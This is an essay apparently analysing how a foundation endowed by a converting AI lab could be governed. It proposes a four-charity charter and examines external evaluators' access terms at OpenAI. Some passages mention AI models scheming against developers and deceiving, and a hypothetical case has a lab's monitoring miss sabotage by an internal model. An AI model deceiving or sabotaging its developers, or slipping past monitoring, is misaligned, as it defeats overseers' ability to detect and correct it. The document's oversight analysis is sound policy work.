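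In autumn 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed that its votes allowed it to change Novo Nordisk's leadership. The company had been losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its shares had fallen by more than half from their 2024 peak. The Foundation wanted to replace more of the board than the company's chair, Helge Lund, would accept. Lund and six other directors stepped down, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, the Foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, took over as the company's chair.

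OpenAI's Foundation has not intervened in its company since the restructuring the way Novo Nordisk's owner did. But Novo Nordisk's owner intervened to make the company more competitive, which also suited its endowment. The Danish record shows that foundations can be patient and even forceful owners. It offers much less evidence that one would give up a large profit to protect the public, which an AI foundation may have to do.

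### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust has no endowment to protect, so they would lose no money if delaying a release halved the company's value. Christiano was one of the first trustees, before he left for a government post in 2024.

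This solves the problem of the Foundation's $14 billion loss but leaves other problems. The trust chooses directors but has no published power to halt a release itself, so it depends on the people it appoints. One of them, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, brings more business experience than knowledge of AI safety. Like OpenAI's committee, the trustees also need the company to tell them what is going on.

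Anthropic's trust is easier to undo than a charity's control. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic and some long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms, but they are the parties it is supposed to restrain. No attorney general has the role at Anthropic that California's has at OpenAI, because Anthropic was never a charity.

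### Mission Health, HCA and Dogwood

In 2019 the nonprofit Mission Health sold its hospitals in western North Carolina to HCA, the largest for-profit hospital company in the United States, for about $1.5 billion. The proceeds went to a new foundation, Dogwood Health Trust. Because Dogwood received cash instead of shares, it had no financial interest in HCA's profits and no votes in the company.

Dogwood had a contract in which HCA promised, among other things, to keep certain services at the main hospital in Asheville for ten years. An independent monitor checked compliance, and both Dogwood and the state's attorney general could act if HCA broke these promises. Most conversion foundations got less, because they had no continuing say over how the buyer behaved.

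The contract proved hard to enforce. The monitor's early reviews generally found HCA in compliance, while patients and doctors complained about understaffing and long waits. The attorney general, Josh Stein, sued in December 2023, alleging that HCA had failed to maintain emergency and cancer care as promised. Weeks later, federal inspectors found that conditions at the Asheville hospital had put patients in immediate jeopardy. HCA argued in response to the lawsuit that it had promised to keep the services open but had never promised a particular quality of care.

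An AI company could give the same answer if it had promised only to "prioritise safety". It would find it much harder to explain away a broken promise to let a named outside group test every model for 30 days before release, including models meant only for internal use.

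## A design for a foundation endowed by an AI lab

Suppose an AI lab that began as a charity is worth $400 billion and wants to become an ordinary company. It has agreed with its state's attorney general that charity is owed 25% of its value, or $100 billion. The health conversions offer plenty of guidance on turning such a stake into an endowment, but very little on who should be able to stop a dangerous product. So some terms of the model charter below have much better support than others.

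The charter divides the money among four new charities.

| Body | Endowment | Form | Yearly spending at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight body, which controls the company | $1 billion | Cash | $50 million |
| Testing fund, which pays outsiders to examine the lab's models | $9 billion | Cash | $450 million |
| Research endowment, for work on making AI safe | $30 billion | Shares | $1.5 billion |
| Transition fund, for people whom AI harms or puts out of work | $60 billion | Shares | $3 billion |

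The oversight body and the testing fund may have to do things that lower the lab's share price, so they own none of its ordinary shares.

### The terms in brief

In this table, "evidence" means the known result of using a similar rule in a health conversion. Nobody has run a controlled test of any of these rules.

| Term | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $10 billion in cash and $90 billion in ordinary shares. No executive or director may buy shares in the conversion at a lower price than the one used for the charity. | Evidence |
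| Votes | A trustee votes the charities' ordinary shares in the same proportions as other shareholders vote. The oversight body appoints most of the company's directors and can halt a release or an internal test. | Evidence for the trustee, judgment for the oversight body |
| Share sales | The research endowment and the transition fund each sell between 10% and 25% of their original shares every year. | Evidence for selling in stages, judgment for the range |
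| Directors | An outside committee proposes two people for each seat. Nobody who works for the lab, or owns shares in it or a competitor, may serve. | Mostly judgment |
| Purpose | The charter fixes who should benefit and leaves the methods open. A review takes place every seven years. | Judgment |
| Payout | At least 1% of assets in the first year, 3% in the second and 5% from then on. | Evidence |
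| Reporting | Each body publishes its grants, share sales and conflicts of interest every year, and sets its measures of success before it starts a programme. | Some evidence |
| Lawsuits | The attorney general, the four bodies and five named outside groups can sue. | Some evidence |

### Payment, votes and share sales

A lab spends most of its cash on computing and could not pay $100 billion at once. It could raise $10 billion by selling new shares worth 2.5% of the company. OpenAI raised twelve times as much in one round in 2026, which would weaken a lab's objection that it needs the $10 billion for chips. Taking the remaining $90 billion in shares protects the charities if the $400 billion valuation proves too low, as Health Net's did. The rule on insiders prevents them from buying shares cheaply, as Health Net's executives did. However, 90% of the endowment starts out in a single company.

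The trustee is modelled on WellPoint's voting trust. As in Missouri, the charities could direct their own votes on a takeover.

No health conversion had anything like the oversight body. It would hold shares like OpenAI's Class N shares, and its members, like those of Anthropic's trust, would have no financial interest in the company. Because it would be a charity, an attorney general could supervise it. It would appoint some of the directors, and investors would elect the rest. Only the oversight body could remove the directors it had appointed, so selling ordinary shares would not weaken its control. With $50 million a year, it could employ about 100 people at a cost of $500,000 each, including salaries, computing and overheads, whereas OpenAI's safety committee consists of part-time directors.

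Investors may pay less for a company that outsiders can stop. If the oversight body's powers reduced the lab's value by 5%, the charities' $90 billion in shares would lose $4.5 billion. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, warn OpenAI's future shareholders about this kind of risk, because competitors such as Google and Microsoft have no charity controlling their boards. OpenAI's lawyers seem to have had a similar worry in a 2025 letter to California's attorney general. The newsletter Obsolete, which obtained the letter, concluded that the company feared anything that would slow its fundraising. But OpenAI has since raised well over $100 billion with its Foundation formally in control. The charter would set the restrictions before the conversion, so investors could account for them in the price they pay.

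The oversight body could still lose a confrontation with the lab's employees, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. Its own staff would help it explain its decisions and keep working during a dispute, but a charter cannot stop the lab's employees from leaving.

The sales timetable is looser than those in New York and Missouri, and at the faster end it resembles the California HealthCare Foundation's sale of its WellPoint shares. The two charities would sell between $9 billion and $22.5 billion of shares a year at the starting price, or about 2% to 6% of the company. Directors would instruct the trustee before each year began, which would protect them from suspicion of trading on inside information. The lab might object that it would be competing with its own charities for investors' money. It could reduce this competition by buying back some of the shares, as WellPoint did, and the attorney general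 could let the charities skip a year if market conditions prevented a sale.

### Directors and purpose

Each body would have nine directors, who could serve up to two three-year terms. The attorney general would choose the first boards from a committee's list but would have no part in later appointments. Each board would then fill every vacancy by choosing between two candidates, as in Kentucky. No one could sit on more than one of the four boards.

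A planning committee should be in place before the foundation receives its money. Consumers Union and Community Catalyst recommend that a regulator appoint a committee of community members and experts to discuss a new foundation's mission in public and draft its articles of incorporation. They say their principles apply equally well to conversions outside health care, such as those of student loan organisations. An AI charity's committee would need members from several countries, because its beneficiaries live all over the world, and people who understand the technology.

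The ban on owning shares would exclude many of the people who know the most about advanced models, because AI companies pay their staff partly in stock. Former employees could join a board two years after leaving, if they had sold their shares. Until then they could advise it without a vote. The boards would still lose some expertise, and the record of the health foundations does not prove that independent boards make better grants. The rule is based on a judgment that a charity can hire expertise more easily than it can prevent a large shareholding from influencing a director.

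The purpose clause might read "to protect people everywhere from harm caused by advanced AI, and to help them share in its benefits, whichever company developed it." Each body would also have a narrower clause for its own work. A board could change its methods at any time, but to change who benefits, it would have to wait for the seven-year review, publish its reasons, and persuade both the attorney general and a court. These requirements are much stricter than Wisconsin's two-thirds vote.

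AI may change enough in seven years that the people the transition fund was meant to help no longer need it. The charter therefore defines beneficiaries by their situation rather than their occupation. "People who have lost work because of AI" could mean translators in one decade and accountants in the next. A court should also approve the clause before the lab hands over any money, because a court order would be harder for a legislature to override than Empire's plan was for New York's legislature.

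### Payout, reporting and lawsuits

The payout percentage applies to a body's average assets over the previous three years, so a sudden change in the share price would not immediately double or halve its budget. Promised grants would count toward the payout only when the body paid them, and free use of the lab's own models would not count. The slow start is meant to avoid the trouble The California Endowment had with large early deadlines. The research endowment and the transition fund could be social welfare organisations bound to these duties by contract, an arrangement that worked for the California HealthCare Foundation.

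A foundation probably couldn't spend $5 billion a year on AI safety research today without wasting much of it, but it probably could spend that much well on helping people who lose their jobs to AI. At $10,000 each for training and living costs, the transition fund's $3 billion would support 300,000 people a year.

The reporting rule would require each body to publish an independent evaluation of every large programme, including those that fail, as was done for the Santa Barbara data exchange. Setting the measures in advance would prevent a repeat of what happened with Building Healthy Communities, whose board approved new goals in the seventh year. The attorney general would also publish the appraisal behind the 25%. Aguilar and Bracy say that no independent appraiser confirmed that OpenAI's nonprofit received fair value. Outsiders cannot settle the point while the estimate by Delaware's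 bank is unpublished.

Full disclosure could help criminals if a report described a model's weakness before the lab had fixed it, so the testing fund could withhold such details for 90 days. Grant officers might also write less candidly if they knew the public would read their assessments. This is a real drawback, but Missouri's foundation has operated under an open meetings law.

The main reason to let outside groups sue is that consumer groups in Georgia recovered a foundation's money after the state had given it up. The planning committee would choose five groups, and the lab would sign a contract giving them the right to enforce the charter. They would have to give the attorney general 90 days' notice before suing so that the state could act first. Elon Musk's claim failed because he sued too late, so the time limit for suing would run from the date when the relevant facts became public.

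A competitor could use such a group to harass the lab. To limit this, the charter would disqualify any group that took money from another AI company, and groups could sue only to enforce the terms, not for damages. Some weak lawsuits would still be filed, and the lab would have to pay lawyers to defend against them.

### Four bodies instead of one

A single foundation would be cheaper to run and could move money quickly as AI changed. Dividing the endowment among four foundations would require four boards and four sets of accounts, and would duplicate some work. No study of the health conversions compares one large foundation with several smaller ones, so the choice is a matter of judgment. California created two foundations from Blue Cross, but mainly for tax reasons.

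The transition fund and the testing fund should be separate mainly because their conflicts of interest differ. If a single $100 billion foundation did both jobs, a director who approved a damaging test of the lab's models would also be reducing the money for displaced workers, so even a director who wasn't greedy might hesitate. Separate boards also make capture harder, because a governor or chief executive who gained influence over the transition fund would have no say over the testing fund.

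The four bodies also need to spend at different speeds. The research endowment could spend far more than 5% a year and eventually close, while the transition fund has to be ready for job losses whose timing nobody knows. At the seven-year review, the attorney general and a court could move up to a tenth of the research endowment's or the transition fund's assets to another body, but could not take money from the testing fund.

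The transition fund should not pay for harm that a company is legally responsible for, because the charity would then be providing the lab with cheap insurance. If a chatbot injures someone and the developer is liable, the fund could help the person at once and recover the money from the developer later.

### Why evaluators need money from outside

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, and the terms show what an endowment could and could not fix. Anthropic was first to promise access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged in September 2026 that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the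 programme fell far short of the pledge.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Its staff can read the models' raw reasoning and study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. But OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.

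That last restriction matters a great deal because OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Under these terms, Transluce could have found the problem beforehand but could not have published its results. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the full report, and Transluce can take complaints to it directly, but most of the committee's members apparently also sit on the company's board.

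Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has six people embedded at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work in public as an essential part of the deal. Under further terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not demand that Apollo cut a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. A worried employee's warning might therefore never reach the public, although Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

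Such controls do not always change a report much. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, let OpenAI review an earlier report before publication and did not change its conclusions (METR 2025). METR did remove one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared the published version of an OpenAI paper with an earlier draft to examine how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice on setting clear risk thresholds, so readers lost some evidence about whether the company had followed that advice.

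Funding can also make an evaluator dependent on a lab, though less visibly. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, so someone else has to pay the salaries, but OpenAI supplies the computing, equipment and office space. The OpenAI Foundation plans to fund independent testing, but an evaluator that took its grants would depend on a board made up mostly of the company's directors. When OpenAI offered $2 million in grants for research on AI's harms, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that some observers called it "grantwashing", because small sums could give researchers conflicts of interest without addressing the largest risks.

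Goodfire shows another way a lab can influence its examiners. It studies the internal workings of models, and its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that might receive such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer, even if it never takes a fee.

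With five years of guaranteed funding, an evaluator could refuse bad terms, say publicly why, and still pay its staff. The testing fund could support about 450 evaluators if each cost $1 million a year, including computing. Apollo's whole pilot amounts to two years of one person's work. Evaluators might become reluctant to criticise the fund, but that is less dangerous than reluctance to criticise a lab, because the fund does not build AI models.

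Money alone would not give the testing fund access to the lab's models, so the lab would have to grant access in the contract that creates the four bodies. The fund's evaluators would choose which models to examine, including internal ones. The lab could object to a particular evaluator only on grounds of security or a conflict of interest. It could ask the evaluators to cut trade secrets or dangerous details from their reports, and the oversight body would settle any dispute within 30 days. The testing fund would list every refusal in its yearly report.

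The lab might be less open with evaluators it did not choose, and its employees may consult lawyers before talking to people they don't know. That could make the first few assessments worse, but only evaluators the lab cannot dismiss can tell the public when it stops cooperating. The contract would also bind only the lab that converted. The testing fund could pay for tests of other companies' public models, but it would need their consent or a new law to examine anything internal.

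### How the charter compares with other proposals

OpenAI's own advisory commission addressed many of the same questions in its July 2025 report, after hearing from more than 500 people and 100 organisations over three months (OpenAI Nonprofit Commission, 2025). It recommended that the nonprofit have guaranteed permanent funding, stronger conflict-of-interest rules, regular public reports and continued supervision by attorneys general. It also wanted the nonprofit to pay for independent safety research and tests by trusted outsiders, and suggested trying an "AI dividend" in a tribal or rural area where automation had replaced workers.

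The model charter shares most of these aims, but the commission set no minimum payout, no timetable for selling shares and no limit on directors who also sit on the company's board. It described independence as the directors' "highest loyalty" to the mission, which outsiders can hardly check. It also wanted the company to guarantee the nonprofit's funding, which would leave the nonprofit dependent on payments from the business it was supposed to oversee. An endowment that the nonprofit can sell and reinvest is safer than such a guarantee.

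In OpenAI's statement on the report, the board thanked the commission for "valuable input" but did not commit to any particular recommendation. It later created the community fund the commission wanted, and in October 2026 the Foundation announced a second round of $50 million for 163 nonprofits. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), recipients may use any company's AI tools or none, which answers the worry that the grants would serve as marketing. The commission's proposals on spending have therefore had more effect than its proposals on independence.

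The Eyes on OpenAI coalition wanted a much more complete separation. CalMatters reported that the coalition argued for more than a year that the attorneys general should make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit, citing Blue Cross of California as the precedent. Richard Tate, who runs the California Wellness Foundation, signed the coalition's petition and compared the choice facing California's attorney general with the conversions of the 1990s, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. In a press release, the Economic Security Project, whose California branch belongs to the coalition, put the assets at $180 billion or more and called on the attorney general to revisit his agreement with OpenAI.

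Since the restructuring, the coalition has concentrated on enforcement. It asked California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, as Russell reported in The Sacramento Bee. In July 2026 it urged the federal securities regulator to pause OpenAI's stock market listing, or attach conditions to it, until the company disclosed the risks in its governance.

The model charter adopts the coalition's position on independent boards and diversifying the endowment. It departs from the coalition by giving control of the company to a separate body with no shares to protect.

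Altman's proposed national fund would cover labs that were never charities, which the model charter cannot do. A legislature that liked the idea could send the shares to independent bodies like these four, with the same timetable for selling them, to avoid giving regulators a stake in the companies they oversee.

### Three tests

The first two tests use the same simplified assumptions as the earlier worked example. Each year, the research endowment and the transition fund each sell a fifth of their original shares, and the price changes just before the third sale. The last column shows what the $100 billion would be worth if a single foundation had taken it all in shares and sold none.

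| Share price | Oversight body and testing fund | Research endowment | Transition fund | Total | All shares, none sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $10 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Falls by 70% | $10 billion | $17.4 billion | $34.8 billion | $62.2 billion | $30 billion |
| Rises fivefold | $10 billion | $102 billion | $204 billion | $316 billion | $500 billion |

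After a 70% fall, the charities would have about twice as much as a foundation that had held all its shares. The testing fund would lose nothing, which matters because a lab in financial trouble may cut its safety work. The three-year average would limit the drop in the transition fund's minimum spending that year, from $3 billion to about $2.6 billion. Without the average, the minimum would fall to $1.7 billion, possibly just as a slump was putting more people out of work. The charities would still have lost $37.8 billion, and faster sales would have prevented only some of that loss. Selling a quarter of the shares each year would have left them with $68.5 billion.

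If the price rose fivefold, critics would accuse the directors of giving away $184 billion. The directors could answer that the rise had only about one chance in seven, assuming the starting price was fair and these were the only two possible changes. The charter should state that directors who follow the timetable have not breached their duties, because fear of a lawsuit would otherwise push them to hold on to a rising stock.

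A bigger weakness in the charter is that the testing fund would still have $9 billion after the lab's value rose to $2 trillion. An automatic top-up from the other charities' gains would again give the testing fund a financial interest in the lab's share price. The seven-year review could instead transfer money from the research endowment once the endowment had sold its shares, but the testing fund might be too small for several years before the review.

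For the third case, suppose a team paid by the testing fund discovers soon after the conversion that the lab's monitoring misses sabotage by an internal model. The lab delays its next product, and its shares fall by 10%. The research endowment and the transition fund together lose $9 billion. The testing fund loses nothing, and none of its directors has a job or shares at the lab.

The lab could ask the team to cut the worst findings from its report, but the oversight body would decide. It could refuse the team's next request for access, but the refusal would become public and the testing fund could sue. The transition fund might urge the oversight body to be gentler because it had just lost $6 billion, but it would have no vote there. The lab's best tactic would be to comply slowly and incompletely, much as patients and doctors accused HCA of doing in North Carolina. The charter therefore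 protects the researchers' money well, but it gives weaker protection to their access.

Even the present OpenAI Foundation has funded a critic. It gave $450,000, with no special limits on advocacy, to PICO California, a community organising network in the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. PICO stayed in the coalition and kept asking for larger grants. This is a good sign, but a campaign for more grants costs the company far less than a finding that delays a product.

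### What the OpenAI Foundation could adopt now

The OpenAI Foundation's board could adopt several of these terms by its own vote, without a new agreement with the attorneys general or investors. The obstacle is the overlap between the two boards. The most useful steps would be to:

- set up a separate testing charity with its own board and $5 billion in cash, which would take less than 2% of the Foundation's stake;
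- commit to a rising minimum payout that reaches 5% of assets within three years and counts only money paid;
- ask an outside committee to nominate people with no role at the company for the next four vacancies;
- let the directors with no seat on the company's board decide how many ordinary shares to sell each year, starting with small amounts while investors can still vote to remove the company's directors;
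- write the private-foundation rules on self-dealing into its by-laws, and extend them to the company's contracts with businesses that directors partly own;
- publish the safety committee's response to each report it receives from Transluce and the other evaluators.
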